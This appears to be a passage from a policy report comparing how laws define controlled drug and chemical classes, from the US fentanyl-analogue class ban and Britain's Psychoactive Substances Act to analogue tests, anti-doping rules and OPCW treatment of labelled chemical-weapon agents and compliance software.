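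The order could last only two years, with a possible third. To make it permanent, DEA needed the federal health department to evaluate the class on eight factors, including its potential for abuse, effects on the body and risk to public health. The department normally evaluates one substance at a time. DEA asked it to evaluate the whole class in February 2020, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which carries out these evaluations for the department, concluded that this was impossible. Throckmorton (2021), in *The Overdose Crisis*, gave Congress the FDA's reasons: the class was vast, data existed for fewer than 30 members, and some of those tested did not act like opioids. WHO had made a similar objection in 1997, when Spain asked the United Nations to control the relatives of every listed psychotropic drug.

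That left the decision to Congress, which extended the order ten times, with the final extension running to 30 September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)* (2025). Congress then passed the *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025), or HALT Fentanyl Act, which put the class in Schedule I permanently. The printed law gives the signing date as 16 July 2025, while the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025) gives 17 July.

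### Five kinds of change

Fentanyl has a central ring, called piperidine, with a nitrogen atom at one end. That nitrogen carries a phenethyl group, which is a phenyl ring on a two-carbon link. A second nitrogen, attached to the other end of the piperidine, carries another phenyl ring (the aniline ring) and a short chain called a propionyl group. The Act covers any substance that differs from fentanyl by one or more of five changes.

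| Part of the molecule | Change that keeps a substance in the class |
|---|---|
| Phenyl ring of the phenethyl group | Replacement with any other single ring |
| Phenethyl group | Attachment of any of eight types of chemical group |
| Piperidine ring | Attachment of any of ten types of chemical group |
| Aniline ring | Replacement with another aromatic single ring |
| Propionyl group | Replacement with another group of the same general type (acyl) |

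A chemist can combine these changes, so the class grows quickly. Suppose there were only five options for each change, counting "no change" as one of them. The number of combinations would be

5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 3,125,

including fentanyl itself. At a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives (2021), a White House drug policy official put the number of possible analogues at up to 4,800, counting only relatively simple modifications.

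The Act's list of permitted changes is closed, but the Act does not limit the size of the new acyl group or what a chemist may attach to a replacement ring. Although the Congressional Research Service describes the class as finite, the number of substances in it therefore depends on how large a molecule one is willing to count. The British nitazene definition avoids this problem by limiting molecular mass.

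The class excludes substances that DEA has scheduled individually and those named in another schedule. Remifentanil, a surgical painkiller whose structure fits the definition, therefore stays in Schedule II. The 2018 order also excluded any substance with FDA approval or an FDA exemption for clinical trials. The Act's definition does not repeat that exclusion, so a class member in clinical trials stays in Schedule I unless the government exempts or reschedules it.

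The Act allows but does not require the Attorney General to publish a list of substances that fit the definition. A substance's absence from the list "does not negate the control status of the substance". The list would thus work like the indicative lists under the Stockholm Convention, but a mistake could be much more serious because a person who relied on it could go to prison. A compulsory list of the members found so far would have been more useful to laboratories and would have cost little. Filter's *DEA Bans More Fentanyl Analogs, Months After Class-Wide Scheduling* reports that DEA has in any case continued to name individual members since the Act passed.

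### What tests of the members have found

Opioids produce their main effects by activating a protein on nerve cells called the mu opioid receptor. This relieves pain, but it also slows breathing, which is how an overdose kills. A chemical that activates the receptor is an agonist. An antagonist, such as naloxone, occupies the receptor without activating it and can reverse an overdose. A small change in structure can turn an agonist into an antagonist. Naloxone closely resembles the agonist oxycodone, and the government kept naloxone in Schedule II until 1974.

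The first results supported DEA. By March 2021 the health department had evaluated 15 members of the class, and GAO reports that all 15 were agonists with high abuse potential. However, DEA had chosen them from the 27 members that forensic laboratories had reported between 2017 and 2019. Dealers have little reason to sell an inactive drug, so these 15 are poor evidence about the thousands of members that nobody has sold.

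By December 2021 the FDA had examined more than 25 members of the class and found some that did not activate the receptor. One appeared to block it, so it might become a treatment for overdoses. Throckmorton did not say how many were inactive. *The Overdose Crisis*, testimony from the National Institute on Drug Abuse, cites published research on two other members of the class. Mirfentanil has shown low potential for abuse, and researchers expect the same of AT-202, which they have studied as a possible painkiller.

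GAO also counted 31 analogues that would have fitted the definition if DEA had not already listed them by name. Five of these, or 16 per cent, were in Schedule II because they had medical uses. This shows that analogues of this kind can be useful drugs, but the 16 per cent figure cannot be applied to the untested members, because drug companies had deliberately developed some of the listed analogues for medical use.

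DEA had tried to exclude substances known to be harmless from the 2018 definition. In 1985 it temporarily banned benzylfentanyl and thenylfentanyl because their structures resembled those of controlled drugs, but it lifted the ban a year later after finding no evidence of abuse potential. The 2018 definition does not cover either substance because both have a one-carbon link where fentanyl has a two-carbon link.

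The tests prove that the class is over-inclusive but cannot show by how much. The error seems fairly small among members already on sale but could be much larger among those nobody has made. Westlake (2025), an emergency doctor who calls himself the main architect of the policy, points out that nobody can go to prison for trafficking a substance that does not exist. That answers much of the objection about punishment but not the objection about research, because a chemist looking for a new antidote needs to make substances that do not yet exist.

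### New analogues after 2018

Supporters of class control say it removes the reason to invent new analogues, and they often cite GAO's figures. Laboratory reports of analogues that DEA had not listed by name fell 89 per cent, from 7,058 in 2016 and 2017 to 787 in 2018 and 2019. Morgan Griffith, who led the bill in the House, told members that GAO had found a 90 per cent fall in analogues entering the country, according to the Congressional Record's *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025).

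The figures do not support such a strong claim. GAO counted drugs that American laboratories had identified, not imports, and did not try to determine why the count fell. DEA had also listed 11 analogues by name shortly before the class order, so the later figure leaves them out. Laboratories reported those 11 analogues 5,065 times in 2018 and 2019. Adding these reports back gives a total of 5,852, only 17 per cent below the earlier one. Much of the apparent fall therefore came from leaving out the named analogues. The class order may still have served its purpose of discouraging dealers from replacing the 11 with new variants.

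The definition also excludes opioids with a different core, however dangerous, such as the nitazenes, which spread after governments restricted fentanyl and its relatives. Some relatives of fentanyl also fall outside the class, because a chemist could make a change other than the five listed. China's 2019 class control covers only four kinds of change, but American officials told GAO that it is slightly broader and includes some of the chemicals used to make fentanyl.

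### Alternatives that Congress considered

The Modernizing Drug Enforcement Act, a 2019 bill, would have added "mu opioid receptor agonists" to Schedule I. Because this definition is based on effect, it would cover both nitazenes and fentanyl analogues that activate the receptor, but not substances that block it.

A class defined by activation of the mu opioid receptor would include morphine and many other prescription painkillers, so it would need exceptions for medicines. It would also include AT-202, which activates the receptor but seems to lack the usual dangers, so the receptor test can still cover too much. DEA's main objection to using effects was that nobody would know whether a new substance was illegal until a laboratory had tested it, whereas under a structural definition the formula alone is enough to tell.

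Health officials replied that including effects in the definition would leave fewer harmless substances to remove later. Congress had already combined the two approaches for synthetic cannabinoids in 2012, when it required that a substance both belong to one of five structural families and act at the cannabinoid receptor. A similar rule for fentanyl would have excluded inactive fentanyl-related substances. It would not have covered nitazenes, and prosecutors would have had to obtain test results for each new drug.

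Congress could also have let the order expire and returned to listing substances by name. This would have avoided banning untested substances, but DEA had already needed 17 separate listings in about three years. Federal public defenders pointed out that harmful analogues would remain illegal under the Federal Analogue Act. Prosecutors answered that such cases require several expert witnesses and that different juries can reach different conclusions about the same substance. The SIFT Act of 2023 would have listed the best-known analogues by name and also controlled the class.

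### A way out for harmless members

The most useful proposal was a quick way to remove members that turn out to be harmless. Under the Biden administration's 2021 plan, the health department would have concentrated on a substance's action at the mu opioid receptor and considered three other factors only if there was evidence on them. If the substance had less potential for abuse than the drugs in Schedule V, the mildest schedule, the Justice Department would have had to remove it from control within 90 days. If its potential was higher but still below that of drugs in Schedules I and II, it would have moved to Schedule III within the same period.

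Several bills, including the SAFE Act, contained a fast route out of Schedule I, but the HALT Fentanyl Act does not. A harmless fentanyl-related substance can leave Schedule I only through another act of Congress or the ordinary procedure, in which the health department considers all eight factors and DEA then makes a formal rule. Removal can be slow even when the evidence supports it. DEA temporarily banned the stimulant TFMPP in September 2002 and did not lift the ban until March 2004, after the health department declined to recommend control.

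The omission is hard to defend. Congress put these substances in Schedule I without evidence on each one, yet anyone who wants to remove one must now produce a full evaluation, which may be the first the substance has had. DEA officials argued that the danger of Schedule I drugs justifies the usual standard of evidence. This is a good reason for caution with a drug that has already failed an evaluation, but a weaker reason for keeping a substance in Schedule I when nobody had evaluated it before the ban.

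### Access for researchers

The Act makes research easier for all Schedule I drugs, including fentanyl-related substances. Researchers had complained of overlapping reviews by their institutions, their state, the DEA and the FDA, which could take more than a year in total. The DEA approved all 28 applications to study the class between February 2018 and January 2020. The federal review of a complete application took a median of 56 days and ranged from 19 to 216 days.

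A researcher who already has a Schedule I or II registration can now start work 30 days after notifying the Justice Department. If a researcher has no registration, the department must approve or formally challenge the application within 45 days. Both rules apply only to research that certain federal departments conduct or fund, or that involves a drug with an FDA exemption for trials. Other changes let colleagues at one institution share a registration, and let registered researchers continue their work when a substance they are studying is added to Schedule I, if they apply within 90 days.

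DEA argues that class control has had little effect on research, citing the 36 researchers registered to study the class in November 2024. By July 2025 there were 38. These registrations show that research was possible before the Act, although Griffith told the House that it could not legally take place without the bill. The figures do not count any scientists who chose another subject to avoid the paperwork. The faster route also requires researchers to give the name and quantity of each substance, which suits the study of a known drug better than a search through hundreds of new ones.

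### The dispute over penalties

Federal law already set minimum prison sentences for trafficking large amounts of fentanyl or "any analogue" of it, but lawyers disputed how those minimums applied to the new class. The Act adds fentanyl-related substances to those provisions by name. Trafficking 100 grams of a mixture containing an analogue can bring a minimum sentence of ten years. Supporters note that 2 milligrams of fentanyl can kill, so 100 grams of the pure drug could hold 50,000 lethal doses. Opponents reply that the sentence depends on the weight of the whole mixture, so 100 grams of powder with only a trace of the drug can bring the same minimum.

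Civil rights groups also objected that prosecutors no longer have to prove that a substance in the class has a harmful effect. Their letter to congressional leaders, published by Human Rights Watch as *Groups Urge US to End Emergency Scheduling of Fentanyl-related Substances* (2021), warned of more pretrial detention, more imprisonment and wider racial disparities. The Biden plan would have dropped minimum sentences based on quantity unless the drug was directly linked to a death or serious injury, and would have let courts reduce a sentence if the substance later left Schedule I. Republicans thought it arbitrary to exempt such potent drugs while keeping minimum sentences for cocaine.

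Their objection is reasonable for potent members of the class, but it does not justify a minimum sentence for an inactive one. The Act could have kept the minimums for proven opioids and still allowed resentencing for the rest. Few defendants appear to have been affected so far. Federal prosecutors had used the class order in only eight cases by December 2020, while courts sentenced 1,023 people for trafficking fentanyl itself in the 2020 fiscal year alone. Supporters can read the low number as a sign of deterrence, and opponents as a sign that the class was unnecessary. Later federal sentencing figures generally do not separate class members from analogues listed by name, and the Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider requiring agencies to record them separately.

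## Definitions by effect or by similarity to a listed drug

Even a broad structural definition leaves out a drug with a new chemical core, as British officials found when the orphines followed the nitazenes. An effect-based definition avoids this limit by ignoring structure. A similarity test still compares a new drug with a listed one, but it does not specify in advance which changes to the molecule it covers.

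### The wording of the Psychoactive Substances Act

*An Evaluation of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (Burgess, 2021) reports that an estimated 250 or more British "head shops" openly sold new drugs in 2013, often labelled as plant food or bath salts. Whenever the government banned one product, manufacturers could offer a slightly different one. Ministers hoped to end this cycle with the Psychoactive Substances Act, which took effect across the United Kingdom on 26 May 2016.

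The Court of Appeal's *Chapman & Ors, R v* (2017) sets out the Act's definition of a psychoactive substance as any substance that can produce a psychoactive effect in a person who consumes it, unless the Act exempts it. A substance has a psychoactive effect if it changes the person's "mental functioning or emotional state" by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. The definition does not depend on chemical structure and sets no minimum strength or level of harm.

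This definition alone would cover coffee and beer, so the Act exempts caffeine, alcohol, nicotine and tobacco, food, medicinal products and drugs already controlled under the Misuse of Drugs Act. The offences also depend on purpose. To convict someone of possession with intent to supply, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew or suspected that the substance was psychoactive and intended somebody to consume it for that effect. A shop can therefore sell glue for repairs. Supply carries a maximum sentence of seven years. Simple possession is an offence only in prisons and other places of custody.

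While Parliament was considering the bill, ACMD (2015) warned that it was "almost impossible" to list every desirable exemption, and that the ban might cover harmless or even helpful herbal remedies. According to the Academy of Medical Sciences' *Psychoactive Substances Bill*, scientists worried about the effect on research, and a committee added an exemption for it in October 2015. The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) later found no evidence of harm to any exempt trade or activity. Some researchers disagreed. Burgess quotes a pharmaceutical chemist who said that the broad wording made it easy to break the law and that many institutions found it easiest to avoid such work. One chemist's account is weak evidence of a general effect, and the offences do not cover laboratory work on substances that nobody will consume, but cautious universities may still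 avoid it.

The definition is also too narrow. As Burgess points out, it omits the chemicals used to make drugs, because many of these have no psychoactive effect themselves.

A deeper objection is that the Act applies whether or not a substance is dangerous. In March 2015 the ACMD had advised that nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, was not harmful enough to control under the Misuse of Drugs Act, yet the new law banned its recreational supply. Supporters can answer that nobody knows how harmful a new drug is until people have taken it, so a law that waits for evidence of harm leaves the first users unprotected. This argument is strong for drugs that have only just appeared, but much weaker for nitrous oxide, which people have inhaled for pleasure since the eighteenth century.

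### Proving that a substance has an effect

A chemist can compare a molecule with a structural definition on paper, but can't tell from its formula alone whether it changes anyone's mood. The ACMD told the government in 2015 that human experience was the only definitive evidence, and that it usually went undocumented. Laboratories can instead test in vitro, outside the body, whether a substance acts on the same targets as known drugs. The ACMD cautioned in a follow-up letter (2015) that no biochemical test could guarantee proof in court. According to a UK Parliament transcript, when MPs raised the problem with Les Iversen, the council's chair, he called it "the critical point".

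In August, ACMD (2015) proposed a different definition, which would have covered compounds whose action on the central nervous system, or in a laboratory test, was identical or pharmacologically similar to that of controlled drugs. This would have combined an effect-based definition with a similarity test and made the laboratory result part of the legal definition. It would also have excluded drugs that worked in an entirely new way. Parliament kept the broader wording. By October, ACMD (2015) was supporting a detailed forensic strategy and advising the Home Office on in vitro testing.

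Under the resulting procedure, a forensic laboratory first identifies the seized substance by matching it to a reference sample. If government scientists have already tested that compound, they supply statements and an expert witness. Otherwise, the police or another agency must commission tests before deciding whether to prosecute. According to the Home Office, several Crown Court judges have accepted such evidence for synthetic cannabinoids.

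Much of the work therefore has to be done only once for each substance, because later prosecutions can reuse the results, but it starts again with every new compound. In 2025 the ACMD recommended psychoactivity tests on H4-CBD, a widely detected relative of a cannabis compound, because the existing evidence conflicted. Until that conflict is resolved, sellers cannot be sure whether the Act applies to H4-CBD.

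### Poppers and the question of indirect effects

Alkyl nitrites, or poppers, are liquids whose vapour gives a brief high and relaxes smooth muscle. Men who have sex with men use them widely, partly to make intercourse easier. The government thought throughout the bill's passage that the definition covered them. In March 2016, the ACMD advised that only substances acting directly on the brain were psychoactive. It believed that poppers worked by widening blood vessels outside the blood-brain barrier, so they affected the brain only indirectly.

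The minister accepted this advice in *Psychoactive Substances Act and the alkyl nitrites (“poppers”)* (Bradley, 2016), two months before the Act took effect. She described the indirect effects of poppers as unique and expected no consequences for other substances. She also ended a review of whether to exempt poppers, because a substance outside the definition needs no exemption.

Defendants in nitrous oxide cases soon made much the same argument. In 2018 the Court of Appeal rejected it in *R v Rochester*, holding that the Act covers indirect effects too. The ACMD's *Alkyl nitrites* (2024) explains that this made it uncertain again whether selling poppers was lawful. The council also noted newer research suggesting that poppers might act on the brain directly after all, because they release nitric oxide, which nerve cells use as a signal.

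The Home Secretary asked for advice on an exemption in August 2020, and the council recommended one in May 2024. At the end of 2025, more than seven years after *Rochester*, the council was still waiting for a reply. The court's reading is the more natural one, because the Act does not specify how a substance must affect the nervous system. The problem arose from relying on an interpretation to exclude poppers instead of a named exemption, which would have been safer.

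### When laughing gas is a medicine

Doctors and dentists use nitrous oxide as an anaesthetic, and caterers use small canisters of it to whip cream. In August 2017, judges at two Crown Courts dismissed prosecutions over the gas. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Government says nitrous oxide is still illegal despite prosecution failures* reports that both courts concluded it was an exempt medicine.

Four people convicted in other cases then asked the Court of Appeal for permission to challenge their convictions. One of them, Sonny Chapman, had kept 13,800 canisters in a storage unit and claimed that nearly all were for his catering business. Their lawyer argued that a substance with medical benefits is a medicinal product whatever its maker or seller intends.

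The court disagreed. The exemption used the European law definition of a medicinal product, under which courts consider each product's composition, use, distribution and risks. Europe's highest court had already held that a substance that changes bodily functions without benefiting health is not a medicine. These canisters came from the catering trade, and the defendants meant to supply the gas purely for recreation. The gas in a hospital cylinder is therefore exempt, while the identical gas in a cream canister may not be. A chemist applying a structural definition could classify both the same way.

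The defence also offered a late paper by David Nutt, a neuropsychopharmacologist, who thought that only a brain-imaging study in humans could prove a direct psychoactive effect. The Court of Appeal refused to admit it, saying that the law did not require such a study and that Nutt had questioned the prosecution expert's evidence without clearly concluding that the gas had no psychoactive effect. The ruling made the definition much easier to apply, because few new drugs will ever be tested in such studies.

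The uncertainty nevertheless affected people's behaviour. In September 2017 festival staff caught a man named Halpin with 1,709 canisters of nitrous oxide. He said he had believed the gas was not legally psychoactive because of news of the collapsed trials. He asked to wait for the *Rochester* judgment and offered guilty pleas two days after it. According to Crimeline's *Halpin [2019] EWCA Crim 892*, the sentencing judge did not reject his account but pointed out that the ban had received wide publicity.

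Halpin's case exposed another gap in the Act, which sets the same maximum penalty for every substance, however harmful. Judges had to look for the nearest equivalent controlled drug, and Halpin's judge treated nitrous oxide as slightly less harmful than a typical Class C drug. In November 2023 the government made nitrous oxide a Class C drug by name, against the ACMD's advice. Dealers now face up to 14 years in prison, and possession for wrongful inhalation is an offence, according to The Independent's *Drug dealer first to be jailed for possessing laughing gas since ban*.

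### What changed after the ban

The 2018 review compared conditions before and after the Act, looking for evidence at each stage of a chain from enforcement to availability, use and harm. It had no comparison group because the ban covered the whole country. The government further complicated the comparison by moving many synthetic cannabinoids to the Misuse of Drugs Act in December 2016, seven months after the ban began.

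The clearest result was the end of open sales. In replies six months after the Act took effect, 44 of the 46 police forces together identified 332 retailers that had stopped selling new psychoactive substances and 31 head shops that had shut down. Police had made 492 arrests by then. But some sales had ended before the Act took effect. Scottish authorities had almost ended retail sales after an operation in October 2015, and one English officer said 14 of the 24 shops in his area closed before police could deliver a warning letter. The coming ban may have prompted some of these closures, so they do not show the Act was unnecessary.

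Street dealers became the main source of these drugs, especially synthetic cannabinoids. Prices rose and availability fell, although the evidence for this comes mostly from interviews. The share of adults in England and Wales who reported using new psychoactive substances in the past year fell from 0.7 per cent in 2015–16 to 0.4 per cent in each of the next two years. Nitrous oxide use did not change noticeably. Synthetic cannabinoids remained common in prisons. Deaths linked to new substances fell in England and Wales but rose in Scotland.

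New substances also kept appearing, though the figures came from few samples. The Home Office suggested that manufacturers could still gain by avoiding the Misuse of Drugs Act, which has heavier penalties, and that many were designing drugs to evade the laws of other countries. A blanket ban can remove a new molecule's legal advantage only in the country that adopts it.

Burgess thinks the Home Office was too generous and that the Act failed to achieve most of its aims. He calculates that 261 prosecutions in England and Wales led to 171 sentences, leaving 34.5 per cent without a conviction, compared with about 6 per cent for all drug offences. The gap may partly reflect the difficulty of proving these cases. However, he counts every prosecution without a sentence as a failure, and some of those cases may have been unfinished.

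The evidence Burgess uses to suggest that use was rising among homeless people is also weaker than it looks. Among people entering treatment for these drugs, the share with a housing problem rose from 32 to about 45 per cent between 2015–16 and 2018–19. But the total entering treatment fell from 2,042 to 1,363, so the number with a housing problem fell slightly, from about 650 to about 610. His objection to the review's narrow focus is more persuasive, because closing shops is a smaller success if organised criminals take over the trade. Humphries (2022) similarly finds a gap between politically expedient legislation and real reductions in harm.

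### Ireland's earlier ban

Ireland had already introduced an effect-based ban in its Criminal Justice (Psychoactive Substances) Act 2010. The Act covers substances that stimulate or depress the central nervous system and cause hallucinations or a "significant" change in such things as thinking, behaviour or mood. It also covers substances that cause dependence. The British definition does not require a significant effect, so the Irish one is less likely to cover mild substances but gives prosecutors more to prove.

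Most of Ireland's roughly 100 head shops closed within months. As in Britain, the new definition was only part of the cause. The government had also banned about 200 substances under its ordinary drug law in May 2010, three months before the Act took effect. Past-year use of new psychoactive substances fell from 3.5 per cent of adults in the 2010–11 national survey to 0.8 per cent in 2014–15. Prosecutions were rare, and Irish police said in 2015 that scientists could not give them the evidence they needed. An effect-based ban can therefore close shops whose owners want to obey the law, even when prosecutors would struggle to convict someone who kept selling.

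### How the American similarity test works

The United States adopted a similarity test in the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act of 1986, usually called the Federal Analogue Act. The test applies to substances not yet on the federal schedules and excludes approved medicines. Prosecutors must prove three things.

1. The substance's chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a drug in Schedule I or II.
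2. Its stimulant, depressant or hallucinogenic effect is substantially similar to that of such a drug, or greater. Alternatively, the defendant claimed or intended that it would have such an effect.
3. Somebody intended it for human consumption.

If all three are true, the law treats the substance as a Schedule I drug. The statute's punctuation and its use of "or" leave room to argue that either similar structure or similar effect is enough. Most courts require both, partly because alcohol or caffeine might otherwise count as an analogue.

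The second step excludes some chemicals that a purely structural rule would wrongly cover. A new chemical that blocked the opioid receptor, as naloxone does, would not meet the effect test, however closely its structure resembled that of a listed opioid. The alternative test, based on claims, covers sellers who advertise a powder as a substitute for cocaine. The third step concerns intended use, and sellers have often printed "not for human consumption" on their packets. In 2018 Congress provided that such a label is not enough by itself to show that a product was not meant to be consumed, and allowed courts to consider other evidence, such as its price. If a tiny packet of bath salts costs far more than ordinary bath salts, it is probably meant to be consumed.

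Chemists disagree most about the first step, deciding whether two structures are substantially similar, because chemistry has no agreed threshold for this. The synthetic cannabinoids JWH-018, a Schedule I drug, and UR-144, which sellers introduced later, show the difficulty. They share the same pair of joined rings, five-carbon tail and linking group, but differ in what is attached to the link. JWH-018 has a naphthyl group, which is two flat, joined rings with ten carbon atoms, while UR-144 has a three-carbon ring with four methyl groups.

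Leaving out hydrogen, JWH-018 has 26 atoms and UR-144 has 23. The shared part has 16 atoms, so it makes up

16/26 ≈ 62% of JWH-018 and 16/23 ≈ 70% of UR-144.

Two chemists can describe the same molecules correctly and still disagree about which features matter, as experts did in federal prosecutions over UR-144. One can say that most of the molecule is unchanged, and the other that replacing a large flat group with a small one of a different shape creates a different type of compound. They could try to settle the matter by asking which features affect the receptor, but that would bring the second step, on effects, into the first, and the structural requirement would add little.

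A jury then has to choose between the experts, and its verdict does not bind the next jury. This is a disadvantage compared with the British system, where an appeal court's ruling on nitrous oxide settled the question for later cases. Defendants have also argued that the phrase "substantially similar" is unconstitutionally vague. The best argument for the American test is that prosecutors can use it as soon as a new drug related to a listed one appears, so the legislature doesn't have to ban thousands of untested molecules in advance. But the first drug in a new family may not be similar enough to any listed drug to qualify.

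### The anti-doping formula

The World Anti-Doping Agency, which sets drug rules for international sport, uses a hybrid listing. Several categories in its Prohibited List name many substances and then add others "with a similar chemical structure or similar biological effect(s)". Either kind of similarity is enough, which makes this broader than the American test as most courts read it. Athletes can find the substances they are most likely to meet by name, and the general phrase covers redesigned versions. The narcotics category, however, is a closed list of names.

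An older version of this formula proved useful in 2003, when a coach sent American anti-doping officials a syringe containing an unknown steroid. A Los Angeles laboratory identified it as THG. THG was not listed, but the rules also banned "related substances", and it closely resembled gestrinone, a listed steroid. The British sprinter Dwain Chambers received a two-year ban for using THG.

The formula needs exceptions, just as the British Act does. Caffeine is a stimulant, for example, so the agency states that it is not prohibited. Athletes are responsible for whatever testers find in their bodies, even if they did not mean to cheat, so an uncertain boundary is harsher on honest competitors. Such broad wording is easier to defend in sport than in criminal law because the usual penalty in sport is a ban from competition.

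### Harder to evade, harder to apply

The best argument for defining drugs by their effect is that a manufacturer can change a molecule in many ways but has to keep the effect customers pay for. Under the British Act, showing that the molecule is new is no defence. The defendant has to challenge the evidence of its effect, rely on an exemption or deny that it was for consumption. A similarity test is easier to evade, because a large enough change in structure can take a drug outside the definition even if its effect remains.

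The best argument against both kinds of definition is that people may not know what the law covers until a laboratory or court has decided. Burgess argues that the British Act conflicts with the principle of maximum legal certainty. That objection is less convincing for a dealer who sells a powder expressly as a way to get high, and so knows its effect, than for sellers of poppers or H4-CBD, since officials or scientists have themselves been unsure about those substances. The American test creates more uncertainty, because even a seller who knows exactly what a drug does cannot be sure how a jury will compare its chemical structure with that of a listed drug.

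Britain has eased the burden of proof by moving important substances from the effect-based ban to its ordinary drug lists. In June 2017 it moved 29 drugs at once, including the opioid U-47,700 and 16 benzodiazepine sedatives. Prosecutors then had to prove only what the substance was, and courts could impose heavier penalties. The two systems can conflict, however. In December 2016 the ACMD had recommended temporary orders for U-47,700 and several of those sedatives, but the minister refused because temporary orders contain no possession offence. The orders would have made it legal to possess the drugs in prison, where the effect-based ban already prohibited it.

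## Deciding whether a particular substance or species falls within a class

A class entry is useful only if someone can tell whether a particular drum of chemicals or crate of timber belongs to the class. To apply this membership test, the person checking must establish what the item is and then decide whether the definition covers it.

The people who decide whether a substance falls within a class have very different information. A customs officer usually has a form with a chemical name or registry number and "just seconds" to decide whether the shipment is a concern, according to the Stimson Center's *The Nonproliferation Compliance Cheminformatics Tool (NCCT) Moves to Field Testing*. A company knows the structure of the chemicals it makes but relies on suppliers' paperwork for those it buys, which is why carmakers struggled to trace chlorinated paraffins in their parts. A laboratory can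 analyse the substance itself, but only after somebody has decided to sample the shipment.

### Where names and registry numbers fail

In 2015 the OPCW's Director-General asked its Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of 25 independent experts, how states should treat certain variants of scheduled chemicals. *Advice from the Scientific Advisory Board*, by Timperley, Forman and colleagues, describes the disputes behind the request. Two concerned versions of sarin in which deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen, replaces some of the ordinary hydrogen.

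In one version of deuterated sarin, the deuterium is in the methyl group attached to the phosphorus atom. Some people argued that "methyl" in the schedules means a carbon atom with three ordinary hydrogen atoms, and that this version was therefore on no schedule. In the other version, the deuterium is elsewhere in the molecule, and some argued that this version belonged with the precursors in Schedule 2. Sarin falls under a family entry, so a structural definition can also fail if its readers disagree about what the words for parts of a molecule mean.

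Registry numbers cause similar trouble for chemicals that the schedules list individually.

| Scheduled chemical | Variant | Registry number of the variant |
|---|---|---|
| HN2, a nitrogen mustard | Form containing carbon-14 | None |
| Sulfur mustard | Form containing sulfur-35 | Differs from the one in the schedule |
| BZ, an incapacitating agent | Two mirror-image forms | One for each form, neither in the schedule |
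| Sulfur mustard and O-mustard | A 60:40 mixture once used in munitions | A separate number, not in the schedules |

HN2 with carbon-14 has no Chemical Abstracts Service number because the service assigns one only after a substance appears in a publication. Both ingredients of the mixture are on Schedule 1, but an officer who searched the schedules for the mixture's own number would not find it.

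In the OPCW's *Response to the Director-General's Request to the Scientific Advisory Board* (2016), the board said that a chemical's "molecular parent structure" should determine whether it is covered. This means the atoms in the molecule and the way they are joined, regardless of their isotopes or their arrangement in space. Registry numbers would be used only to help find a chemical.

Replacing an atom with a heavier isotope of the same element is the smallest change a chemist can make to a molecule, and it leaves the part that makes the molecule toxic in place. The board therefore presumed that isotopically labelled agents are as dangerous as ordinary ones. Even in an ordinary sample of sulfur mustard, about 5 per cent of the molecules naturally contain a heavier sulfur atom.

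The case is less obvious for stereoisomers, because their toxicity can differ greatly. Soman has four forms, and in mice the lethal dose of the weakest is more than 130 times that of the strongest. The board still advised treating all forms alike, mainly because the usual manufacturing methods produce them together. A rule that exempted the weaker of two mirror-image forms would also require laboratories to run an extra test to tell them apart, because the two share nearly all their physical properties.

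The board also recommended adding data on labelled chemicals to the OPCW's analytical database. A heavier isotope changes the mass that an instrument measures, so a laboratory may not recognise the labelled form from data on the ordinary one.

All this is advice to the Director-General and the member states. It interprets the schedules without amending them, and a government can still read an entry more literally. The United Kingdom has followed the advice since April 2017, using chemical structure to decide which chemicals need a Schedule 1 licence and including salts that some entries do not mention. Officials first consulted users and exempted products such as shellfish-poisoning test kits, which contain the scheduled toxin saxitoxin, and some cancer treatments with tiny amounts of nitrogen mustard. The more inclusive test therefore caused some over-inclusion, even for chemicals that the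 schedules name.

If only the printed numbers counted, states might fail to declare or license labelled chemicals, and inspectors would then not know about them. The convention's general definition of a chemical weapon would still cover a stockpile of labelled sulfur mustard, so the board went too far in warning that a state could hold one "arguably legitimately".

### Why officers find families hard

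The Stimson Center's *The Nonproliferation Cheminformatics Compliance Tool (NCCT) Proof-of-Concept* (2023) describes the problems an officer faces when checking a form against the lists by hand. The exporter may have used a different name from the one on the list. For example, pinacolyl alcohol, a precursor of soman, has at least 11 names. The form may also include quantities, concentrations or packaging details that a non-chemist can't easily separate from the name, and several lists may apply at once. Holding a harmless shipment costs the exporter money, so officers are under pressure to have a good reason for stopping one.

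Even a trained chemist needs time to work out whether a molecule fits a family entry, and printed guides don't necessarily help. Argonne National Laboratory's *Cross Reference for Export-Controlled Chemicals* (2020), a booklet for identifying chemicals on several international lists, generally leaves out chemicals that a list covers only through a category.

The Australia Group names every precursor on its list so that an officer can check an export without knowing chemistry, but this works only when the exporter's form uses a name or number on the list. If the form uses an unfamiliar synonym or describes an isotopically labelled variant, the officer still needs chemistry to tell whether the substance is listed.

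### How structure-matching software works

Software can determine for an officer whether a chemical falls within a controlled class. Costanzi and colleagues built a prototype, the Nonproliferation Cheminformatics Compliance Tool, for a project that the Stimson Center leads. The tool checks a chemical in four steps.

1. The user enters a name, a registry number or a structural identifier, which is a line of text that records a molecule's atoms and the bonds between them. A chemist can draw the molecule instead.
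2. The program converts the entry into a chemical structure.
3. It standardises the structure, so that the salts, labelled forms and other variants of one chemical all give the same result.
4. It compares the result with a database of controlled chemicals. The database holds an exact structure for each chemical that a list names and a generic structure for each family.

In the last step, the program matches a molecule to a family by finding the family's fixed core in it and checking that the entry permits each group attached to that core. When the team entered a precursor of the nerve agent VX, the program placed it in family entry 2B10 of the chemical weapons schedules, where neither its name nor its number appears. The program also found the chemical on lists from the Australia Group and the World Customs Organization, both of which list it by name.

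The third step follows the Scientific Advisory Board's advice by treating a labelled chemical as its parent. This choice is legal as well as technical, because in a country that reads the schedules literally, the program would flag chemicals that the law does not cover. Costanzi and colleagues accept that each country would need a version adapted to its own law.

The prototype failed most often at the second step, because it relied on commercial software that could not convert every name and registry number. For a labelled form of the same VX precursor, both the name and the registry number failed, but the structural identifier worked and gave the same three matches. In tests in June, October and November 2022, users had to look up some chemicals in outside databases before the prototype could check them.

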